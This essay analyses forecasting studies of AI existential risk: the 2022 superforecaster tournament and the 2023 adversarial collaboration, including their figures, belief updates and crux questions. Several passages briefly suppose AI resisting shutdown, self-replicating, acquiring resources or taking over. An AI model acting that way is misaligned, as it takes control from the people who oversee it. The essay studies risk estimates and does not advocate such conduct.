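Karger described the tournament's design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In the first stage, participants forecast alone. The organisers then formed separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and participants could revise their forecasts after talking to teammates. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for another round of debate. Finally, each team looked at other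 teams' predictions, and everyone could revise once more. Participants wrote over five million words in total.

The tournament had 59 questions. Every participant had to forecast the long-range risks and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions on subjects such as the cost of the largest AI experiment.

The organisers could pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that resolved in 2024 or 2030, but they could not reward a correct prediction of extinction. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probabilities and also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say, and they earned more if those predictions were close. The organisers also gave prizes for good written rationales. One participating superforecaster suspected that reciprocal scoring encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence that was hard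 to put into words, though he thought the incentive was weak.

### What the two groups said about AI

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament for the 29 or 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters who answered, and the gap between the two groups on both scales.

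| AI causes | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 5.3 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 2.1 |

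The groups disagree more in percentage points the further ahead they forecast, but less in log-odds. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. A superforecaster at 0.38% would need arguments with a combined likelihood ratio of about 8 to reach the experts' 3%, and participants did not supply such arguments in four months of debate. That ratio is slightly less than that of the single piece of evidence that took Ada from 10% to 50%.

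The superforecasters who read Carlsmith's report for Good Judgment at about the same time gave a median of 0.3%. Their question had an earlier deadline and covered outcomes short of extinction, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Still, there is no sign that reading a long, careful case for worry left them much more worried than the tournament's superforecasters.

The groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its consequences. The AI experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. Karger thought the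 main disagreement was over whether regulators would intervene and whether progress would bring danger.

The teams' written rationales contain most of the familiar arguments. Sceptics wrote that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to reach, and that humans would fight back or refuse to hand over critical systems. More worried participants replied that an AI might only need to succeed once, could use engineered diseases or weapons not yet invented, and might have a reason to act first to avoid being shut down. They also expected people to give AI control of important systems because it would be much more efficient.

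A survey after the tournament asked people to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, in order to remove the disagreement about timing. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a much smaller relative gap. But the survey question didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. During the tournament, superforecasters had put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, and experts of all kinds had put it at 6%. The rise may therefore come partly or wholly from the change of wording, so these results don't show that the groups differ largely about when AI becomes dangerous.

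### Is the gap special to AI?

If experts simply worry more about whatever they study, the AI figures would be weak evidence about AI itself. We can partly check for this by looking at the figures for the other risks.

| Risk by 2100 | Experts in that field | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
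| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Other pathogen kills over 1% of people | 8.14% | 3.62% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | about 1 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. In relative terms, the two groups disagreed about extinction from nuclear war almost as much as about extinction from AI. The nuclear gap is small in percentage points only because both groups thought nuclear extinction unlikely.

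The disease figures come from Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023). They use a lower threshold of 1% of humanity, so they don't match the definition of an AI catastrophe. The two groups disagree much more about the worst outcomes from disease. Clancy calculated the yearly extinction risk from new biotechnology implied by each group's tournament forecasts, and the experts' figure was about 140 times the superforecasters'.

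Part of that biological gap may well come from unequal information that the organisers could not correct. Their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the main tournament did not ask about engineered pathogens that kill over 10% of humanity. One biology expert who took part said he failed to convince superforecasters partly because the same policy kept him from describing several ways of killing large numbers of people that recent science had made possible.

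The groups almost agreed on asteroids and similar hazards. Karger took this to show that experts are not just gloomier about everything or worse at handling small probabilities. Historical records let anyone estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and both groups apparently read them the same way. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so priors have much more influence. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for nuclear war and disease, which seems to reflect a general view of how fragile the world is more than any particular fact about AI.

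The practical disagreement was smaller than you would expect from the numbers. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### How far the groups moved

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side substantially changed the other's views.

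One superforecaster who went through the published results noted that AI experts and superforecasters had come somewhat closer on AI risk, even though the superforecasters had become more sceptical during the debates. The narrowing must therefore have come from AI experts lowering their estimates, and it may show up only in percentage points and not in log-odds. Specialists in existential risk as a whole, whom the organisers counted separately from AI experts, moved in no clear direction.

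Dropout also affects these comparisons. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who left were either more or less worried than those who stayed, the experts' median could change without anyone changing their mind.

Karger acknowledged that the organisers had too little data to measure convergence on the shorter-range questions, and he called this a flaw. The gap matters because shared facts ought to have the most effect on those questions. For instance, AI experts' forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment fell from $10 billion to $180 million after the debates. People may have learned from each other, or different people may have answered the second time.

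### The organisers' explanation

Before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that forecasters in this field face extreme stakes and slow feedback on their accuracy. The 2025 article uses slow feedback to explain why so few participants changed their forecasts. Karger and colleagues find this result puzzling if participants were Bayesians patiently weighing faint clues about the distant future, who should have learned something from each other in four months. It is less puzzling if participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which people are freer to do when no one can prove them wrong for decades.

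In support, they report that participants who were strongly concerned about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The same participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

I'd expect both findings if the explanation is right.

Both also fit other explanations. The lack of movement is less puzzling than it first appears, because Acemoglu and colleagues showed that even Bayesians can study the same evidence indefinitely and still disagree. It therefore suggests only that the participants were not Bayesians of a rather idealised kind. They may have been biased, or they may just have had different models.

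The contrast between long-range and short-range forecasts doesn't settle this either. Someone who thinks AI will become uncontrollable once it passes a certain level has no reason to predict unusual test scores for next year, and so could make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones without any bias towards confirming evidence. Also, a sceptic who gives 0.1% for 2100 is in no more danger of embarrassment than a pessimist who gives 30%, so if distant feedback encourages overconfidence, it should affect low forecasts as well as high ones. In log-odds, the two groups' medians for extinction were furthest apart for 2030, the nearest date. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because humanity's survival until 2030 would hardly embarrass someone who put the risk at 0.02%.

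The overestimates of other people's forecasts are more telling. People who seek out agreeable evidence would probably also misjudge what everyone else thinks, but the same mistake can have a more innocent cause. Someone who finds an argument convincing can reasonably expect other thoughtful people to find it convincing too, especially if most of their friends already do. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. A better test would be whether the concerned participants lowered their estimates after discovering that others were less worried than they had thought. That discovery was evidence that should have lowered their estimates unless they believed, as some did, that the others were poorly informed.

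Forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts with the highest reciprocal scores had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. This may not show that better judges worry less, because anyone who assumes that other people think as they do will score well if their view is common. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve and beliefs about long-term risk, so accuracy about actual events has not yet identified the better judges.

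### What participants and readers complained about

Several participants thought the debates had been too limited to change anyone's mind. One, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten most of the details. He had about a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, and found their hasty notes hard to follow. Another participant could not remember ever changing his mind in a slow exchange of written comments, and kept wanting to arrange calls. A third estimated that only about one in three members of his group joined the discussion. One member of that group believed human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world.

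The number of questions made this worse. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. One superforecaster who was worried about AI would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human-level ability to far beyond it. He thought the discussions had produced most of what they would produce after a couple of weeks, although they continued for nearly three months.

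He also questioned how much the experts knew. He met nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, and believed he knew as much about AI risk as any of the specialists he dealt with. He had seen only a small part of the tournament, and the organisers did check applicants' publications and work histories. But someone can publish respectable work on AI policy without knowing how researchers train a large model. If many of the AI experts were like this, their 3% estimate would be weak evidence of what machine-learning researchers would have concluded from the same debate.

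One participant found that many of the superforecasters he debated thought recent progress in AI was another round of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely at why he disagreed. One blogger who reviewed the results suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other topics. A reader objected that the arguments are easy to understand, since everyone has seen films about murderous machines, and that the sceptics understood the idea perfectly well and found it implausible. Seeing those films doesn't teach someone the case for worry, but the reader is right that a person can understand an argument quickly and still reject it.

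A sceptical participant made the opposite complaint, that most of the concerned people he met had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with serious technical criticisms of the case for worry.

These complaints are compatible. Sceptics may have lacked arguments about how advanced AI could go wrong, while concerned participants lacked knowledge of how present systems work. If each side had learned what the other knew, sceptics might have raised their risk estimates and concerned participants might have lowered theirs. Estimates would have moved very little whether the debate was too shallow to pass on either kind of knowledge or was deep but between people with irreconcilable models.

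Some participants' recollections suggest that information helped when people took it in. One sceptic could not see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. The worried superforecaster pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the sceptic came to think the problem might be solvable. An expert participant recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning considerations that were new to them or correcting misreadings of the questions, though he conceded that the overall change was small. These recollections come from people who believed they were right, so they deserve some caution, but they do show that at least some participants had not started with the same arguments.

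The format in which people give tiny probabilities is another source of uncertainty. In a companion survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a much weaker effect among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and among experts, who mostly had settled views. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of the effect seen in the public could produce or hide an eightfold gap between two medians.

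The tournament gave participants a reason to share evidence but did not ensure that everyone saw it. Each participant saw mainly the arguments their own team raised, and there was no common reading packet. To rule out an information gap, the organisers would have needed fewer questions, longer conversations and some check that each side understood the other. In April 2023 the institute began a smaller project on AI alone, with eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about its risks.

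## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: how far beliefs moved

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2023 project to answer the main complaints about the tournament, which were that it asked too many questions, its discussions were shallow and its experts might not know enough about AI. In the new project, 22 people spent April and May on one central question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. A peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

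An existential catastrophe here meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

### Two groups chosen because they disagreed

The institute drew its eleven sceptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, had written good rationales and had been easy to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the other group, it wanted eleven people likely to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested names, and the institute then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Several of these concerned participants had strong records on short-range forecasts. Because the institute deliberately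 recruited two opposed groups, we can't infer from their make-up how opinion divides among forecasters or experts in general.

The two groups prepared differently. The institute asked the sceptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and other material on AI risk that the funder's staff recommended. Most sceptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from the AI company DeepMind, from Open Philanthropy and from ARIA, a British government research agency. The concerned participants had no matching list of sceptical reading.

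Most of the debate took place on a private online forum. Moderators opened threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in a few times when exchanges turned combative. Every two weeks each participant also had a one-hour video call with one opponent, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The institute paid participants by the hour, and each spent between 25 and 100 hours, with a median of 80 for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group.

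Those totals overstate how much the two sides talked. The 35 calls among 22 people averaged about three hours of moderated discussion per person. Participants spent much of the remaining time on reading, forum posts and forecasts for about three dozen candidate cruxes, and the sceptics in particular chose to spend longer on their forecasts and written reasons. The collaboration was still a far more serious attempt at persuasion than most participants in the tournament had experienced.

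### The gap on two scales

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.4% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Gap between medians, percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Gap between medians, log-odds | 5.8 | 5.3 |

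(Rosenberg and colleagues print 23.8% for the concerned group's final mean, but the individual forecasts they list average 23.4%.)

The gap between the medians closed by about 20% in percentage points but only about 8% in log-odds. Practically all of the narrowing in percentage points came from the concerned group, whereas the sceptics accounted for about two-fifths of it in log-odds. At the start, the median sceptic would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333 to reach the concerned median. By the end, the median sceptic would still have needed very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 208.

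With eleven people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, and in each group the same person held that position at the start and at the end. The concerned group's median fell because that participant went from 25% to 20%. If they had not changed their forecast, the median would have stayed at 25%, and the gap between the two groups' medians would barely have changed in percentage points. The sceptics' median rose because one participant went from 0.1% to 0.12%. The sceptics' mean fell over the same period, away from the concerned group.

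The individual revisions are slightly firmer evidence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, five did not change them and nobody raised one. If revisions were equally likely to go either way, all six would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Pure chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the six were not independent, since they had seen the same news and each other's posts. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error, with no sign of a common direction.

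The two groups' final estimates also nearly overlapped, with the lowest in the concerned group at 2.4% and the highest among the sceptics at 2%. The sceptics' final estimates differed from one another by up to a factor of 20,000, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of 167. Differences among such tiny probabilities may not mean much, but the participants held more than two views.

### What people said had changed their minds

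Participants explained most of their revisions, and three of the six concerned participants who became less worried cited government and public responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and prominent figures in the field were calling for action. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research now looked more achievable. Another, the person at the median, found that people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation. Together these three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's estimates fell in total.

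The third case is harder to classify. Sceptics had argued throughout that society would react to danger, so a concerned participant who began to take regulation into account may have been responding to their arguments as well as to the news. The institute had no control group, so it couldn't separate out the effect of the news.

Of the other three, one went from 4% to 2.4% without giving a reason. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5%, which implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.7, after finding evidence that the record of humans driving related species to extinction was less bleak than they had assumed. This is probably the clearest case in the study of a new fact changing an estimate.

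The last participant went from 65% to 55% and did credit the forum discussions. But they had come to put more weight on futures in which AI takes over without promptly killing everyone, which they gave a 10% chance. Under the study's definition, this counts as a move towards the sceptics, even though the participant had hardly become more confident that humans would stay in charge.

The sceptics' reasons are more varied. One raised their estimate from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because they worried about a period when AI systems would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior to them. Another became more worried after discussing why AI systems might seek power and hearing that the other person's estimate was unexpectedly high, but later decided that regulation would slow the technology and finished at 2%, lower than at the start. A third cut their estimate without explanation,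 then doubled it because most other participants had higher ones, and finished at a fifth of the original figure. The two who cited other people's estimates were treating them as evidence, as they should under the agreement theorems, but both finished less worried than they began.

Some revisions had little to do with AI. One sceptic changed an estimate twice after rereading the definition of a collapse, first on realising that it covered more scenarios than expected and then on realising that such a collapse would probably kill at least 85% of humanity. Another sceptic halved a direct estimate, from 0.2% to 0.1%, after finding that their answers to Carlsmith's series of questions gave a total about a hundredth as large. That gap fits Soares's complaint that multiplying the probabilities of premises pushes a total down. Both changes were larger than the change in the sceptics' median.

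The largest deliberate revision in log-odds came from a sceptic whose estimate started at one in 100 million. This person thought there was perhaps an even chance that events in the next seven years would change the estimate, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. Expecting a higher estimate later is a good reason to raise it now. The sceptic raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Although large in log-odds, the two increases together added less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

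### Could each side state the other's case?

The small changes in belief would reveal little about priors if the two groups had failed to understand each other, so the organisers tested for understanding. They had opponents summarise each other's views during calls, and in a final survey they asked everyone to name each side's three best arguments. They then compared the arguments sceptics gave for their own position with those concerned participants gave for it, and did the same for the concerned position.

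The answers overlapped heavily. Both groups said sceptics believed that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very difficult, that the case for worry rests more on theory than on observation, and that people have a good chance of keeping dangerous AI under control. Both also said the concerned group pointed to rapid progress, the technical difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be incautious, and distrusted base rates (the frequency of similar past events) as a guide to an unprecedented technology. Sceptics also mentioned instrumental convergence, the usual name for Carlsmith's point that power and resources help with almost any goal. One sceptic, writing from the concerned group's point of view, complained about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

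Alex Lawsen, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on the group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. This argument matters because it reverses the sceptics' leading one, much as Soares reversed Carlsmith's by dividing survival into steps instead of catastrophe. Only one concerned participant is quoted as giving it in the survey, though others made the same point on the forum and in a call.

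The sceptics were much more likely than the concerned group to name precaution, the argument that people should prepare for a disaster of this size even if it is improbable, as one of the best arguments for concern. Someone can accept that argument without raising their estimate of the probability. Many sceptics regarded their own low estimates as worryingly high.

Rosenberg and colleagues call the results "moderate evidence" against the view that the groups disagreed because they had not engaged with or understood each other. In their conclusion they call it "strong evidence", but "moderate" fits better. They concede that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. They did not directly ask participants during the project whether their opponents understood them. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the other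 group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three dissatisfied. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong.

Readers also disagreed about this. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suspected that the sceptics hadn't thought deeply enough about the arguments to judge their strength. Another, who had spent hundreds of hours on the subject, replied that the sceptics' points were good and that the first commenter just disagreed with them. Eighty hours is enough to learn the arguments, but whether it is enough to judge them depends on how much a person needs to know about, say, how training shapes a model's goals. Survey answers of a sentence or two can't show how much knowledge is needed.

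In a more demanding test, a position's supporters would try to tell genuine statements of it from imitations written by its opponents. The organisers could also have given participants an unfamiliar objection and asked them to answer it as the other side would, which someone who had only memorised the headings probably couldn't do.

The study therefore makes it hard to believe that the sceptics gave low estimates because they had never properly heard the main arguments. It does much less to rule out another kind of information gap, differences in tacit knowledge, because people could hardly pass on such knowledge in three video calls.

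### The concerned group had less to learn from

The sceptics read the case for worry, questioned its advocates and worked for more than twice as long as the concerned participants, so their lack of movement is fairly informative. The study was much less likely to reveal anything the concerned participants were missing, because they met sceptical arguments mainly on the forum and in the calls, from opponents who were mostly generalists. In a discussion about the price of computing power, one sceptic warned the others that the question was completely outside his or her expertise. A concerned participant who wanted a detailed technical case against the risk had few people to ask.

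For a fairer comparison, the organisers could have let the sceptics choose a reading list of the same length and invite their own outside experts, perhaps machine-learning researchers who think the danger is exaggerated. If the concerned group's estimates had still not moved, that would have been better evidence that the two groups interpret the same information differently.

Recruiting through the funder's network has a similar drawback. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group, helped choose the sceptics' reading and supplied one of the outside speakers. Recruiting this way does answer the complaint that the tournament had lacked people who could argue the case well. But people in the same network tend to have read the same things and to give weight to each other's opinions, so the eleven concerned experts may provide far fewer than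 eleven independent judgements. Their starting median of 25% was also well above the 5% that AI researchers gave in the large survey, although the two questions differed.

The sceptics were also unusual because they had all been through the four-month tournament, and the institute invited people who had given low estimates there. Anyone the arguments had already persuaded was therefore unlikely to qualify. A study that starts with people who remained unconvinced will probably find less persuasion than one that starts with a random group. Selection can also make beliefs appear to move more, because people chosen for an extreme answer often give a less extreme one when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much either effect contributed.

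### Debate without new results

In *AI #55*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed the study as a "failed attempt at adversarial collaboration" in which minds did not change. Changing minds is a high bar, because opponents in other fields seldom convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. When asked whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, about 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too mixed to classify. Several in the last group said the work had shown when each side's theory held, without proving either side right.

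Many of those scholars had a finished experiment to consider, which the participants in the AI project lacked. The two camps had agreed only on questions whose answers would mostly not arrive until 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves observe that the groups started with different priors and then got little new evidence from discussion and online comments. On this account, beliefs moved roughly as little as we would expect from Bayes' rule when everyone knows the main arguments. This small change doesn't show how the two sides would respond to a striking new observation.

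The definition of catastrophe may also have distorted the comparison. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from an AI takeover. He thought the economy would typically boom after a takeover and that the AI systems, or whoever held power, would keep some people alive. Josh Rosenberg replied that the institute had tried a broader definition but had struggled to say precisely what would count. He added that its concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough.

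The organisers also asked about a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median was 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. The gap in log-odds was 3.8, compared with 5.3 for the original question, so some but not most of the original disagreement was about whether a few people would survive. The question leaves out a takeover in which few people die, which the sceptics may or may not find more plausible.

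### Who had more reason to be biased?

David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament but not in this study, thought the result should worry the concerned side. He thought that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade careful people after many hours is probably not an exception. He also thought the two sides had unequal motives. If people who work on AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history, and their work has the appeal of a story about salvation and damnation. A superforecaster would lose very little by deciding that the risk was 2% or 3%.

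Other commenters objected that the institute had picked these sceptics for their low estimates, so it was odd to treat them as neutral judges. One added that several members of the concerned group had forecasting records at least as good as the superforecasters', and that those records came from geopolitical questions resolved within months. Sceptics may also have motives for keeping their estimates low. A prediction of doom could damage a reputation for calm, accurate forecasts, and they have already put a low number on record. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, which doesn't support the idea that this group was the more stubborn one. But most of that fall came from people who attributed their change to events outside the collaboration, so it doesn't prove that they were open to their opponents' arguments.

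Mathers replied by combining the results of the two studies. The tournament failed to persuade superforecasters who hadn't been chosen for their views on AI, and the more sceptical among them remained unpersuaded after debating under much better conditions. He concluded that ordinary superforecasters would probably not have changed their forecasts in the second study. That is a reasonable guess, but neither study gave a representative group of superforecasters both enough time and well-informed opponents. One of the two domain experts on the sceptical side argued more modestly that the sceptics could have raised their estimates by a few points once the debate exposed holes in their early thinking, and that their not doing so is some evidence.

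Temperament might explain why both sides changed their beliefs so little. The institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and answered emails more readily, which suggests they were more conscientious. A commenter proposed that the concerned participants might be more open to strange ideas and more inclined to see the world as dangerous. Traits like these hardly change in eight weeks, and they might influence a guess about 2100 far more than a forecast for next year.

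Nobody measured the participants' personalities, so this remains speculation. If it were right, by Hanson's argument each side would need a reason to think its own temperament was the better guide to AI.

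## Which questions would change each side's mind

Discussion barely changed either group's views, but the participants also searched for cruxes, the questions whose answers they thought would change their minds. If the two sides disagree mainly about what will happen with AI in the next few years, events will settle much of the dispute. If they would still disagree after seeing the same events, they must interpret those events differently or have started with different priors.

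### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks Rosenberg and colleagues chose about eleven of the most promising and turned them into forecasting questions, on which each participant spent about ten minutes. This produced 33 quick questions in total. The organisers then wrote four more detailed questions, three of them reworked from quick questions, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each.

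For every question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, P(C), and their probability of catastrophe if it was, P(U|C). (C stands for the crux and U for the "ultimate question" of whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.) Together with a person's overall estimate, P(U), these fix the probability of catastrophe if the answer is no:

P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / (1 − P(C))

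The same arithmetic shows when someone's forecasts contradict each other. Someone who gives a crux a 10% chance of happening, and catastrophe a 50% chance if it does, can't put the overall risk at 1%, because the first two figures imply at least 5%. The organisers dropped 13 of 647 sets of answers, six for contradictions like this and seven because they implied that catastrophe was certain or impossible if the crux didn't happen.

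The table gives the median answers to nine of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people and may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance of yes: concerned, sceptics | Concerned: catastrophe if yes, if no | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
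| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 2%, 23.8% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
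| AI causes two disasters, the second about ten times larger | 5%, 0.25% | 17%, 23.4% | 1.3%, 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before release | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in one year (by 2070) | 43%, 2% | 26%, 19.8% | 0.5%, 0.1% |

Most participants seem to have treated a yes answer to a question as evidence about the state of the world, and not only as something that would itself raise or lower the danger. For example, new AI regulations might make people safer, but a participant could still be more worried if they were passed, because governments might have been responding to something alarming.

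### How much an answer is worth

A good crux needs a reasonable chance of happening as well as a large effect if it does. The value of information (VOI) combines the two. It is how much a person expects the answer to one question to change their belief about another. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the change with logarithms, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. When a probability moves from p to q, the size of the change is

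D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happens. D is then how much better someone who now believes q expects to score by reporting q instead of p. VOI averages D over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

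In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. If it doesn't, her estimate falls to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the move to 28% has a size of 0.00797 and the move to 15.7% has a size of 0.00267. Weighting them by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of 0.0045.

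To interpret that number, we can compare it with the most Alice could learn. A perfect question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens, so her forecast would move to 100% with probability 20% and to 0% with probability 80%. Its VOI would be 0.2 × log(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log(1/0.8), which is 0.217. The self-replication question therefore has a VOI of about 2% of the maximum, which was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

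The sceptics' VOI figures are far smaller, largely because a consistent person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, or more than a 0.4% chance of rising to 25%. Even the perfect question has a VOI of only 0.0034 for this person, compared with 0.24 for someone at 25%. A sceptic who expects to learn little by 2030 may be open to evidence but doubt that it will appear.

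Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each crux, but kept the sceptics' own estimates of the probability of catastrophe given each answer. For the question about an evaluator's findings, the median VOI rose about 120-fold. If the concerned group is right about how likely such findings are, the sceptics should expect to learn far more from this question than they do now.

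### Each group waits for its own people

For both groups, the most valuable question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's top question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say their estimate of the risk had halved. For the median concerned participant, it was worth 2.4% of the maximum possible value. The sceptics' top question, worth 1.15%, was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5% or more. Most of the sceptics were among those superforecasters, so they were partly predicting their own answers.

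Each group would learn less from the other's authorities. The median concerned participant would learn 0.43% of the maximum from a change of mind among superforecasters, while the median sceptic would learn nothing from one among alignment researchers. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they weren't convincing now, a later change in their views might not be a reason to follow them.

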